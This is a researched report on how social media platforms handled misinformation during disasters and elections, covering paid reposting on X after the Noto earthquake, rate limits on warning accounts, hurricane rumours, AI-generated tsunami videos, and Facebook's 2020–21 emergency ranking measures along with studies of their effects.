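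X had begun sharing advertising revenue with some users in 2023. To qualify, an account needed a paid subscription and five million views in three months, according to Unseen Japan. Copying posts is an easy way to reach that number, and during a disaster, millions of people are reading about the same subject. Under this system, a plea for help can earn money whether or not it is true.

Shibuya and Nakazato inferred a financial motive from the posts themselves, and acknowledged that some people copied pleas out of goodwill. Journalists at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, found more direct evidence. One of them told the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union about a man in Pakistan who had passed off footage of Japan's 2011 earthquake as footage of the Noto earthquake and received US$75. Payment therefore rewarded at least some of the deception. Payment can't explain all of the rise since 2016, because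 far more than X's payment rules changed in those eight years, and the man from Saitama said he wanted reactions.

X also included one rumour, "artificial earthquake", in its list of trending topics on the first day. Shibuya and Nakazato thought this might have led more people to post about it. The NHK journalist counted 250,000 such posts by the end of the second day, though a count like this can include posts denying the claim.

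The ministry asked companies to act under their existing rules. X labelled unrelated content as spam and suspended accounts that used suspicious QR codes to ask for donations. Meta deleted posts that users had reported and shared information through its Disaster Support Hub, where people can also mark themselves safe. When the ministry later questioned the companies, almost none made clear how many posts or accounts they had acted against in Japan.

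X's users tried to correct false posts through Community Notes, which lets volunteers add context to a post. A note appears publicly only if enough contributors with differing views rate it helpful. Volunteers wrote 2,865 notes about the earthquake and a collision at Haneda Airport the next day. Shibuya and Nakazato did not establish how much the notes limited the spread of false posts.

Stopping the payments would address the incentive directly. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *災害時のデジタル空間における情報流通について* (2026), a discussion paper from July, shows officials still weighing that idea and a requirement to display reliable sources first. They worried about free expression and about who would decide when a disaster begins and ends. Google, Meta and other companies described their disaster measures to the ministry in September, according to MLex's *Japan's MIC hears views of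 Google, Meta, others on harmful online content* (2026).

### Warnings that agencies could not post

During the Noto earthquake, X interrupted a source of accurate information. NERV, a Japanese disaster-warning app, told followers that X appeared to have limited its account because it was posting updates so often. Daily Dot (2024) reported that the interruption was temporary, but it came while people on the coast needed news of the tsunami. NERV urged followers to download its app. Meanwhile, Vice found that an account with paid verification had posted tsunami footage from 2011 as breaking news and received more than 600,000 views.

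In spring 2023 Twitter had a warning that limits on automated posting could block emergency alerts. Early that year it had restricted free access to its API, the interface through which other programs read and publish posts. The US National Weather Service posted its warnings automatically, and in April its tsunami account announced that it could no longer publish all of them. In early May Twitter restored free access for verified government and publicly owned services that post weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notices. The exemption as announced did not cover NERV, which is a private service. Yet public services also had trouble again in July, when another limit stopped posts from DriveBC, British Columbia's road information service.

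Platforms limit frequent posting to reduce spam, but these limits can also block warning services, which post most often when the danger is greatest. The cause is unusually clear because the platform rejects a message that a program tries to publish. Exempting warning services fixes the problem for every account on the exemption list, provided the company draws up the list before the emergency. No one knows how many people missed warnings because of these limits.

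Agencies had good reason to rely on these services. For *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025), Purohit, Buntain and colleagues surveyed about 150 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe and interviewed 11. Those in local agencies valued social media very highly for learning what was happening and for informing the public. The survey measured opinions rather than lives saved, and it ended in September 2022, before Twitter restricted access. But even in Noto, the Japanese ministry's warning about false information received 1.8 million views on X.

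### Hurricane rumours and the people sent to help

Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in late September 2024 and killed at least 230 people. Hurricane Milton reached Florida about two weeks later. Many rumours about the storms concerned the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal relief, and some users claimed that it was blocking donations and seizing goods. False claims received more than 160 million views within days, according to Brookings' *Fighting hurricane misinformation requires aggressive pushback*. Like the view count for Tommy Robinson's posts after Southport, that total doesn't show how much ranking contributed to it.

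Another widespread falsehood, which Donald Trump promoted, was that victims could get only $750. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained that this was a payment for emergency supplies, and that FEMA also offered up to $42,500 to repair or rebuild a home. Someone who believed the rumour might not have bothered to apply. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) described a rumour after the 2023 Maui wildfires that FEMA would seize the homes of people who asked for aid, which gave them an even stronger reason not to apply. Neither account measures how many people failed to apply.

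The effect on relief workers is better documented. BNN Bloomberg's *Misinformation is turning American disasters into toxic battlegrounds* (2024) reported that rumours after Helene disrupted recovery work and led to threats against people trying to help. In Atmos' *The Hurricane Conspiracies Made It Clear—We're Going Climate Delulu*, one survivor said that viral falsehoods had filled a weak internet connection when news from local aid groups and government agencies would have been more useful. By promoting false content, the feed also buried urgent content.

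FEMA responded with a web page that debunked rumours, according to Scientific American's *Why Disasters Like Hurricanes Milton and Helene Unleash So Much Misinformation* (2024). Such a page helps people who already doubt a rumour and look it up, but it doesn't change how platforms rank posts in their feeds. Rumours spread again in July 2025, when people blamed floods in Texas on companies that seed clouds to produce rain. Executives of those companies received death threats, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS also cited a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that verified users were the worst spreaders of disaster falsehoods and that many were trying to earn money from their posts.

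### The tsunami videos of July 2025

On 29 July 2025, a powerful earthquake off Russia's east coast set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Within minutes, people were posting AI-generated videos of enormous waves, some made to look as if they were filmed from aeroplane windows. Many drew millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers responded (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). X's AI assistant, Grok, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled.

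Before such tools existed, someone who wanted footage of a spectacular wave had to find an old video, which a fact-checker could trace. Now anyone can make a new one. The direct harm is harder to establish. A video that exaggerates a real tsunami could send people uphill, where they should go, or it could cause traffic that blocks roads and make people less likely to believe the next genuine warning. Beaty gives no evidence of how the videos affected evacuation.

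He recommends a "crisis mode" in which platforms slow the spread of posts with hazard-related words in the affected region, put official alerts at the top and require an extra click before users repost unverified content. He would also suspend payments for unverified posts that spread quickly. These measures would act on the feed itself, but the first, if used carelessly, could slow requests for rescue. A post from someone trapped in a flooded house is unverified and contains hazard-related words, so platforms would have to exempt such posts or risk repeating what happened in Henan.

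Fake videos that appeared to be AI-generated spread again after an earthquake off north-eastern Japan that December, according to Jiji Press' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025). Old footage works just as well. After another earthquake in the region in April 2026, someone asked in a Chinese-language post how terrifying it had been and shared a video with four clips of shaking cars and buckling pavements. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking group, traced all four clips to Japanese news coverage of the Noto earthquake. Because the footage was real, a detector for AI-generated video would not have flagged any of it.

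## Facebook's emergency measures of 2020 and 2021

In most of the attacks and disasters described so far, platforms had to improvise, but Facebook spent more than a year preparing for the US presidential election of 3 November 2020. Its staff expected a bitter contest and perhaps a disputed result, so they developed 63 emergency overrides, which the company called break-glass measures. Facebook introduced many of them that autumn, began withdrawing them at the end of November, and hurried to restore some after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

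The most detailed account is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack. The staff had internal documents, interviews with employees, and a list of the measures with their dates. The committee's final report had no chapter on social media. The draft still contains misprints and a few conflicting dates.

### Why Facebook prepared so many measures

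Facebook normally relies on classifiers and human reviewers to find posts that break its rules, and in 2020 both were falling short. The pandemic had strained the review teams, and in August staff warned executives that harmful political groups were growing faster than the company's systems could handle. An internal study from 2021, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech and about 0.6 percent of violence and incitement. Rosen (2021) explained in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company had temporary measures ready in case a spike in activity overwhelmed its usual systems.

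The measures worked in different ways:

- Demotion lowered the ranking of posts that probably broke a rule, or that came from users who had repeatedly shared misinformation.
- Source boosting raised news from publishers that Facebook rated highly.
- Limits on recommendations stopped Facebook from suggesting certain groups and pages, though people could still find and join them.
- Comment freezes closed the discussion under posts in groups where hateful or violent comments had become common.
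- The virality circuit breaker limited the spread of fast-rising content before anyone had checked it.

Facebook also capped group invitations, limited live videos that seemed to be about the election, and let software delete suspect posts at lower confidence than usual.

Some of these measures are much harder to automate than others. Demoting hate speech requires a classifier that can recognize it, whereas a program can stop recommending new groups just by checking their creation dates.

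### Demotion by probability

The draft report reproduces figures that a Facebook employee used to explain the trouble with deletion. Facebook let software act against hate speech on its own only at a precision of 95 percent, meaning that 95 of every 100 posts it flagged were hate speech. At that setting, the software found about 1 percent of the hate speech on the site. To find even 10 percent, Facebook would have had to accept a precision below 25 percent.

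Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts. The strict setting catches about 10 of them and flags almost no innocent posts. The looser setting catches 100 but also flags at least 300 innocent posts. Deleting those 300 would be hard to defend, but showing them lower in the feed would do less damage.

Facebook therefore demoted each post in proportion to the classifier's confidence. A post with a 10 percent chance of being hate speech lost 10 percent of its ranking. Written as a formula, the rule is roughly:

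adjusted score = original score × (1 − strength × probability of a violation)

Facebook introduced this demotion for hate speech and graphic violence at 25 percent on 20 October, then raised it to 50 percent on 22 October and 100 percent on 28 October. These percentages probably refer to the strength of the demotion, though they could mean the share of users affected. If they refer to strength, a post with a score of 100 and a 40 percent chance of being hateful would have dropped to 90 at first and to 60 from 28 October.

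A demoted post can still rank first. If X had used this rule with its 2023 weights in the invented wildfire example, the evacuation notice would have ranked above the rumour only once a classifier put the probability that the rumour broke a rule above 65 percent. Still, the employee called these demotions "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence".

Facebook could have used the rule at full strength all year. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, reviewed the rule in April 2020 and at first held it back because he was concerned about its effect on "meaningful social interactions", one of the company's main measures of engagement. He later allowed the rule at full strength, but only as a break-glass measure.

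### The virality circuit breaker

The circuit breaker applied to links to websites that were new or unknown to Facebook and might contain misinformation. It launched on 9 October with a threshold of "100x", which Facebook changed to "25x" on 23 October. The draft report doesn't define the multiple, but it probably compares a link's spread with some normal level. If that level were 1,000 views, the breaker would have tripped at 100,000 views under the first threshold and at 25,000 under the second. A link whose views double every hour would reach the second threshold two hours sooner than the first.

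A rule like this can take effect before fact-checkers reach a verdict, as platforms needed to do after the Southport attack. But Facebook's version covered only links to little-known sites, so it would not have slowed a false claim typed into a post or one from a well-known partisan outlet. John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, wanted to keep the breaker permanently, but Facebook switched it off on 10 December. The staff's list of dates shows no relaunch after the attack on the Capitol.

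### Boosting trusted publishers

Facebook gave each news publisher a secret News Ecosystem Quality (NEQ) score, based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score normally had little influence on the feed. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that in the days after the election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false stories about discarded and miscounted votes were among the most popular news on the site. He agreed to give NEQ more weight. CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, while Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible.

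Zuckerberg had delayed the change in October because he was wary of altering people's news sources just before they voted. Facebook launched it on 7 November, four days after the election. The company had reason to expect it to help, because publishers with low scores produced as much as 70 percent of the material from Facebook pages that attacked the legitimacy of the result.

The NEQ boost is fast because it doesn't require judging each story, but it favors a high-rated site's mistakes over a low-rated site's careful articles. It also does nothing about claims that users write themselves. Much of the campaign to overturn the election took place in Facebook groups, where members supplied many of the claims.

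Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. In December, a spokesman confirmed the withdrawal of the boost and called it a temporary step against inaccurate claims about the election, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted.

### Keeping new groups out of recommendations

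Facebook's classifiers had trouble assessing groups less than two or three weeks old because those groups had published too little. Yet groups do much of their growing in their first days, so a harmful one could become enormous before the classifiers had enough content to assess it. Facebook therefore stopped recommending any group created in the previous 21 days. The staff date this change to 4 October in their list but to late September elsewhere in the draft.

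On 20 October Facebook also stopped recommending all "civic" groups in the United States. A group could qualify if more than 10 percent of the posts that people had viewed or written there in the past week were about politics or social issues. Internal data showed that 14.6 percent of the civic group recommendations people saw were for groups that Facebook later took down for breaking its rules, compared with 0.8 percent for other groups. But in some tests the classifier that identified civic material missed as much as 35 percent of it. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About Donald Trump*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list an internal report on the company's failure to keep political groups out of recommendations in the months before the election. The age limit didn't depend on the classifier, so it could cover groups the classifier missed.

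Neither limit stopped the movement Facebook had most reason to worry about. On 4 November, activists who claimed that Trump had won created a group called Stop the Steal. Facebook removed it less than 23 hours later, when it had 361,292 members. Dozens of similar groups followed. They grew mainly through invitations from members, and 0.3 percent of the members sent 30 percent of those invitations.

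Facebook also limited each person to 100 group invitations a day and later cut the limit to 30, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*. On 4 November, about 400 people in the original Stop the Steal group hit the limit. Facebook's review found that the groups "were regardless able to grow substantially". Organizers used several accounts each and kept spare groups ready in case Facebook closed the main one.

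### The withdrawal

The table lists the draft report's dates for six measures. The draft dates the launch of the comment freeze to 21 January, but it comes before an increase on 23 October, so the month is almost certainly a misprint.

| Measure | Launched | Reduced | Switched off | Relaunched | Switched off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations for groups under 21 days old | 4 October | – | Never | – | – |
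| Virality circuit breaker | 9 October | To 75% on 1 December, 50% on 3 December, 25% on 8 December | 10 December | None listed | – |
| Comment freeze in groups with frequent hateful or violent comments | 21 October (probably) | – | 1 December | After the 6 January attack | 29 January |
| Proportional demotion of violence and incitement | 26 October | To 50% on 2 December | 3 December | After the 6 January attack | 25 January |
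| Demotion of users who repeatedly shared misinformation | 5 November | To 50% on 2 December | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
| NEQ boost | 7 November | To 75% on 1 December, 50% on 3 December, 25% on 8 December | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |

Violence and incitement on Facebook rose after election day, by as much as 45 percent by some counts. By early December the company's metrics had returned to their earlier levels. Facebook aimed to withdraw the measures on 8 December and eventually rolled back at least 34 of the 63. It did so in stages and extended several measures more than once, because staff were still worried about violent comments.

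Facebook turned off three measures too early by mistake: an automatic trigger that disabled comments on threads with a lot of incitement, a block on renaming groups with terms that attacked the election's legitimacy, and the comment freeze. An employee reported the error on 8 December. The company left all three off, reasoning that this was "not likely to be obvious" and that turning them back on wasn't worth the risk. On 6 January, technical faults prevented staff from fully implementing the block on renaming, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

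Facebook had a sensible rule for ending the emergency, but it tracked the wrong numbers, which were counts of content that broke its rules. Claiming that Democrats had stolen the election didn't break those rules, so millions more people could have come to believe it without any rise in violations. Staff tracked how many people viewed such claims, but only for "situational awareness". Facebook identified 321 Stop the Steal groups between election day and the end of November and took action against 43. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the Civic Integrity team behind the break-glass measures, proposed a group to study the problem. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying it would "create momentum and expectation for action".

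The company also had reasons to keep the measures in place longer. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked it to keep them until Georgia's runoff elections on 5 January. Its leaders discussed the request on 3 December and concluded that the measures were for national events that could overwhelm Facebook's normal systems. Congress's certification of the presidential result on 6 January probably met that test.

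On 7 December Facebook's security team judged that the Stop the Steal protests were losing momentum. Twelve days later Trump called his supporters to a "big protest" in Washington on 6 January. Facebook then had more than two weeks to restore the measures it had just withdrawn.

*Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a lower count of "as many as 22" rollbacks, taken from an internal spreadsheet about the company's response to the attack. *Not stopping 'Stop the Steal'*, by O'Sullivan, Subramaniam and Duffy, describes what seems to be the same document, a chart of possible responses, some labelled "US2020 Levers, previously rolled back". The chart covers measures that Facebook was considering that day, whereas the House staff had the full list. If the spreadsheet and the chart are the same document, the two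 counts don't conflict, and the higher one is the better guide to how much Facebook withdrew.

### The return

Rioters began entering the Capitol just after 2 p.m. Users' hourly reports of incitement on Facebook and Instagram rose to about seven times the previous week's level, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Nearly two hours after the first breach, Facebook had activated some of its emergency measures and was still considering others. Managers also approved limits on how quickly certain videos could spread, Fortune (2021) reported.

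That evening, Rosen and Bickert (2021), in *Our Response to the Violence in Washington*, announced "several additional" emergency measures, including automatically freezing comments and demoting posts that probably broke the rules. They didn't mention that Facebook had used versions of both in the autumn and switched them off five weeks earlier. They correctly said that the company had never resumed recommending civic groups.

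Facebook took until 13 January, a week after the attack, to restore the NEQ boost, and another day to restore the demotion of repeat misinformation sharers. It brought back its keyword demotion on 6 January to target the false claim that left-wing activists had carried out the violence. On 12 January it added the false claim that Trump had invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president deploy troops inside the country. Staff could redirect this tool within hours because it needed only a list of phrases, but someone first had to identify the rumour.

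### The dispute over motive

Frances Haugen, a former member of the Civic Integrity team who copied thousands of pages of internal documents, gave the best-known explanation in a CBS interview in October 2021. She said Facebook switched off its safety systems as soon as the election was over "to prioritize growth over safety". In December 2020 the company had divided her team's work among other units, which she took as a sign that it no longer intended to invest in safety. Internal documents show that Facebook had been planning the reorganization for months.

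There is good evidence that concern about growth influenced what Facebook was willing to do. One example, besides Zuckerberg's reluctance over demotions, is an algorithm described by Roose and colleagues that demoted posts users were likely to consider "bad for the world". The algorithm worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce visits.

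The cap on group invitations matches Haugen's charge most closely. The House staff wrote that Facebook withdrew it on 16 December because of its harsh effect on group growth. In February 2021 the company's Growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups. An internal assessment that month found that lower invitation limits had reduced the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 percent, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes the company cared about most. NPR reported, in a story published by Michigan Public, that the limits stayed in place after the election. The staff's account is probably more reliable, since they had the full list of dates and a briefing from the company.

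In Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, the committee's investigators reported "little direct evidence" for their expectation that platforms had held back in the 2020 election to protect their profits. Employees who wanted stronger measures more often met political objections. Tom Cunningham, a former Facebook data scientist, said he had seen a dozen proposals for measuring content quality "diluted or killed", either because they affected conservative material more or because the company couldn't present them as what users wanted. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives also vetoed a plan to notify people who had interacted with false news. Rosen denied that politics was the reason and said the tool had been less effective than the company had hoped.

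The investigators make a convincing case that Facebook feared Republican anger, but most of their examples concern fact-checking, rules on speech and proposals for permanent changes. The investigators don't show that anyone withdrew the measures in December to please Republicans. Political and financial motives are also hard to separate, because executives feared that angry politicians would regulate the company. Growth seems to explain the invitation cap better. For the other measures, the documents mostly show managers following a plan to end temporary measures when their metrics improved.

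Facebook's internal memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections* called the emergency measures "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. It said the limits on live video had affected many harmless broadcasts, some unrelated to the election. The memo described the withdrawal of the measures as "data-driven" and said some had lasted until February. Facebook's Guy Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the Capitol attack on how the company had handled one part of its election work, and said responsibility lay with the rioters and those who incited them.

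Facebook's argument that its emergency measures were too blunt for everyday use is strong for the classifier-based demotions, which affected many innocent posts. It is much weaker for the circuit breaker, which only slowed links to unfamiliar sites and which the head of the News Feed wanted to keep. Around March 2021, Facebook itself made some blunt rules permanent, namely its limits on recommending new and civic groups, and Meta still listed them among its protections for the 2022 midterm elections.

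Facebook may be right that keeping the other measures would not have prevented the attack. Trump and his allies also reached people through television, Twitter and smaller forums, and the Stop the Steal groups had grown while most of the measures were in effect. The House staff concluded that weak rules and poor enforcement contributed more to the attack than recommendation algorithms did.

Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022) sets out the company's later policy on temporary measures. Meta now promises to switch them off only when its signals have returned to normal and it has determined that the risk "on or off our platform" has subsided. The second condition would have been hard to meet in December 2020, when the president was still refusing to concede.

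## Whether Facebook's measures reduced exposure to falsehoods

Facebook's own counts of rule-breaking posts left out most claims of a stolen election. Outside researchers have used a randomized trial, views of news links, a record of reshared posts, and desktop browsing histories to find out whether people saw fewer falsehoods. These data cover different kinds of falsehood, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

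### A trial of two feeds

The trial was part of a joint project by Meta and academics on the role of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election. Meta paid for the research, and the academics had the final say over what they published. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues randomly assigned US volunteers to keep the usual ranked feed or receive a chronological one, with the newest posts first. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Columbia Journalism Review reported a sample of more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram.

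The volunteers had responded to invitations at the top of their feeds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time each day on the platforms than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*.

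Facebook's ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than its chronological feed. The Annenberg School for Communication reports the same gap as a 68.8 percent increase when people switched to the chronological feed. Untrustworthy content made up 2.6 percent of Facebook feeds on average, so an increase of that size would bring it to about 4.4 percent.

People who switched to the chronological feed saw 43 percent fewer uncivil posts on Facebook than people who kept the ranked feed. After three months, the two groups' political attitudes did not differ significantly. But the result on untrustworthy content seemed to show that Facebook's ranking protected people from falsehoods, and some readers took it as a defence of the algorithm in general.

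### How the emergency measures affected the trial

During the trial, Facebook launched many of its break-glass measures and withdrew some of them. The boost for publishers with high News Ecosystem Quality (NEQ) scores, for example, was on for about 33 of the trial's 91 days. It changed the order of posts in the ranked feed but not in the chronological feed. For part of the trial, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing a chronological feed with an emergency version of the ranked feed.

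Random assignment still makes the gap between the two groups credible, but it can't show whether the same gap would appear in an ordinary month. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, where they described all 63 break-glass measures as changes to the news feed. That overstates the problem, because the measures included comment freezes and caps on group invitations, which would presumably have affected both groups in much the same way. But the NEQ boost and the demotions of probable violations did change the ranking.

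To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records how often people viewed links to news articles from more than a thousand sources. They counted a source as untrustworthy if the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check scored its factual reporting "mixed" or lower. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views from untrustworthy sources was about 24 percent lower than in the surrounding months. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

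If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed in the trial would have contained about 59. If emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's count by 24 percent throughout the trial, a ranked feed without those measures would have contained about 78. By this rough calculation, the ranked feed would still contain fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but 22 percent fewer instead of 41.

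The true correction could be smaller, because the trial began 40 days before the election, when few of the measures were in place. It could also be larger, because measures launched in October may already have lowered the baseline that Bagchi and colleagues compared with later months. They also defined untrustworthy content differently from the trial. They rated news sites, whereas the trial, by their account, counted every post from an account with two or more reports against it as untrustworthy.

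*Science*, which had published the trial, printed the critique as a letter with an editorial. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a Wall Street Journal report saying the editors thought the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

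*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later study co-written by Guess, Malhotra and Pan, dealt with the measures more directly. The researchers wrote that, as far as they could tell, Facebook's ordinary feed rules had not changed significantly during the election period, but that the break-glass measures went far beyond those rules. The objection still stands, because a boost for certain publishers changes what people see whether Facebook calls it ranking or an emergency measure. The academics on the study had also asked Meta for more details of the measures. Meta refused, saying that publicity could make them less effective in future, so the academics never had a full record of how Facebook was ranking the feed.

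### A billion reshared posts

González-Bailón and colleagues studied every Facebook post that US adults reshared at least once between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021, just over a billion posts. For each post they built a diffusion tree, a map that starts with the original post and branches each time someone clicks the reshare button. If Alice posts a video, Bret reshares it from her, and Carla reshares it from Bret, the tree has two reshares and is two levels deep. The method misses people who copy and paste a post.

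To protect privacy, the researchers could examine only individual trees with at least 100 reshares. These large trees were 1.2 percent of the total but received 54.5 percent of the views. The researchers classed about 114,000 of them as misinformation because fact-checkers working with Facebook had rated the post, or a matching one, false.

From 1 July to 1 December, the number of large trees fell by about 30 percent overall, about 70 percent for political posts and about 90 percent for misinformation. Daily views of large misinformation trees fell from around 50 million to almost none just before the election. They jumped the day after the vote, fell in late November, and rose again in December, when Facebook was withdrawing its measures.

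The researchers divided the seven months into periods of low and high intervention and calculated the average number of reshares per large tree.

| Period | Intervention | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October | Low | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | High | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 to 31 December | Low | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January | High | 534 | 645 | 798 |

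The average misinformation tree first shrank by 36 percent, compared with 8 percent for political posts and 2 percent for all posts, so a general decline in sharing can't explain the drop. In December it grew by 16 percent while the averages for political posts and all posts fell, as one would expect if Facebook had removed restrictions aimed at false posts.

The evidence from January is much weaker. Misinformation trees shrank by 7 percent, less than the 10 percent fall for all posts. The researchers date this period from 1 January, but Facebook didn't begin restoring measures until the attack on the Capitol five days later. Their data also end on 1 February, before some late-January posts had finished spreading, so the last row is too low by an unknown amount.

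All these averages leave out trees with fewer than 100 reshares. If a measure stopped a false post at 80 reshares, the post was left out of the average instead of lowering it. The fall in the number of large trees is therefore better evidence than the fall in their size.

### Why a policy for Pages and Groups missed individual users

Individual users started 89 percent of the large misinformation trees, but they faced no equivalent of Facebook's main standing penalty for repeatedly spreading falsehoods. That penalty reduced the visibility of a Page, the type of account that businesses, celebrities and news outlets use, after two "strikes" from fact-checkers within 90 days, and of a Group after three.

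Targeting Pages made some sense because a Page can have unlimited followers, while Facebook limits a user to 5,000 friends. Among large misinformation trees, 10.6 percent of those started by Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7 percent of those started by users. But a user's post can also spread from friend to friend. One block of text falsely describing Kamala Harris's position on abortion received 468,000 reshares. The researchers estimated that about 1 percent of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation, so penalizing repeat offenders could have affected much of this activity while restricting relatively few people.

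González-Bailón and colleagues think users dominated the spread of false posts partly because the penalties deterred Pages and Groups. That seems plausible, but the penalties were in force throughout the seven months studied, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Facebook extended the penalties to individual users in May 2021, and the researchers proposed checking whether false posts then relied less on long chains of friends.

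The research has the same gap. Most users' posts contain no link, so a study that rates websites can't detect a false statement that someone types or a misleading video filmed on a phone. When González-Bailón and colleagues classified trees by whether they came from an untrustworthy Page, Group or website, the label covered only about 16,000 of the 114,000 misinformation trees, and users had started 3 percent of those. We therefore can't infer much about falsehoods in posts without links from the 24 percent fall that Bagchi and colleagues found.

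### Visits to news websites

In *Facebook's News Feed Algorithm and the 2020 US Election*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023) examined the NEQ boost using the desktop browsing records of 1.3 million Americans. According to the summary by Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, daily visits to low-quality publishers fell, but traffic to their sites changed little from month to month.

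This is compatible with the larger change that Bagchi and colleagues found, because the two teams counted different things. Bandy and Diakopoulos counted visits made by clicking links on desktop computers, so their data leave out phones. They also leave out the many people who read a headline in the feed without clicking, and a false headline can mislead those people too. Bagchi and colleagues measured the share of views inside Facebook that went to untrustworthy sources.

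A study's result can also depend on whether it measures the total number of visits to low-quality sites or their share of all visits. According to Bagchi and colleagues, Bandy and Diakopoulos found that Facebook sent fewer visitors to both high- and low-quality publishers after the election. Suppose Facebook sends 900 people to high-quality sites and 100 to low-quality ones before a change, then 720 and 80 afterwards. The low-quality sites have lost a fifth of their visitors, but their share is still 10 percent. Their share can also fall because more people are reading high-quality news sources, as they may well do during an election. Bagchi and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking the average number of views per article, which fell for low-quality sources.

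Gogarty (2020), writing for Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, concluded that the boost had failed because right-leaning pages kept their usual engagement in the 20 days after the election. But Facebook designed the boost to favour quality, and a right-leaning page can have a high NEQ score. The 20 days also included four before the boost began. Without the boost, an unusually tense election might have increased those pages' engagement, so steady engagement doesn't prove that the boost had no effect.

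### Testing the explanation

The fall in misinformation began in July, more than three months before the period of high intervention, so the October measures can't explain the early part of it. González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook had been tightening moderation overall as the election approached, and their timeline gives this some support. In August the company removed thousands of groups, pages and accounts linked to militias and to QAnon, a conspiracy movement. In September, according to Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, it agreed to stop treating an angry-face reaction as a reason to promote a post.

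The way posts were selected for fact-checking could also have affected the trend. A post counted as misinformation only if fact-checkers rated it false, and Facebook suggested posts for them to check based partly on signals that probably reflect reach. A measure that slowed the spread of a false post may therefore have made fact-checkers less likely to check it. If they didn't, the post would not be counted, and the measure would look more effective than it was.

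The researchers compare their reasoning to asking whether a man pushed off a skyscraper would have lived if nobody had pushed him, which we can answer without pushing 100 people at random. The analogy is a good defence of using judgment where a trial is impossible, but the man's death has one obvious cause. Facebook launched three relevant measures on 5 November alone and the NEQ boost two days later, while the election itself changed what people were posting. An interrupted time series can't separate the effects of changes that happened so close together.

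The rise in December is stronger evidence than the earlier fall. González-Bailón and colleagues report that the number of large misinformation trees grew about tenfold in early to mid-December, and they saw no ordinary political reason for such an increase after an election. But the increase could have had other causes, since the Stop the Steal campaign was still active and COVID-19 vaccinations began in the United States on 14 December, which gave people a new subject for false claims.

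The timing of the NEQ boost doesn't fit the news-link data very well. Bagchi and colleagues found the lower share of untrustworthy views over a 125-day period. According to dates that January 6 Select Committee staff compiled, the boost was off for 58 of those days, including more than a month starting on 10 December and the last three weeks of the period. Something else must have kept the share low at those times. Facebook never withdrew a related measure that demoted political videos from low-rated news pages, and more people may have been turning to established outlets for news of the Capitol attack and the inauguration.

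In December, false posts were spreading more widely again, but the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources stayed low. This is probably because the two studies cover different material. Most of the December increase came from users, whose posts usually have no link for Bagchi and colleagues to rate.

The virality circuit breaker covered only links to unfamiliar websites, so it probably had little to do with the fall in users' false posts. A more plausible cause is the demotion of people who had repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers rated false. This measure temporarily closed the gap in the standing policy, and Facebook switched it off on 3 December, shortly before misinformation from users surged. But Facebook also ended a keyword demotion of voter-fraud claims on 30 November, and it withdrew or weakened several other measures in the same two weeks. The timing therefore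 can't establish the effect of demoting repeat sharers, though it makes that effect worth testing.

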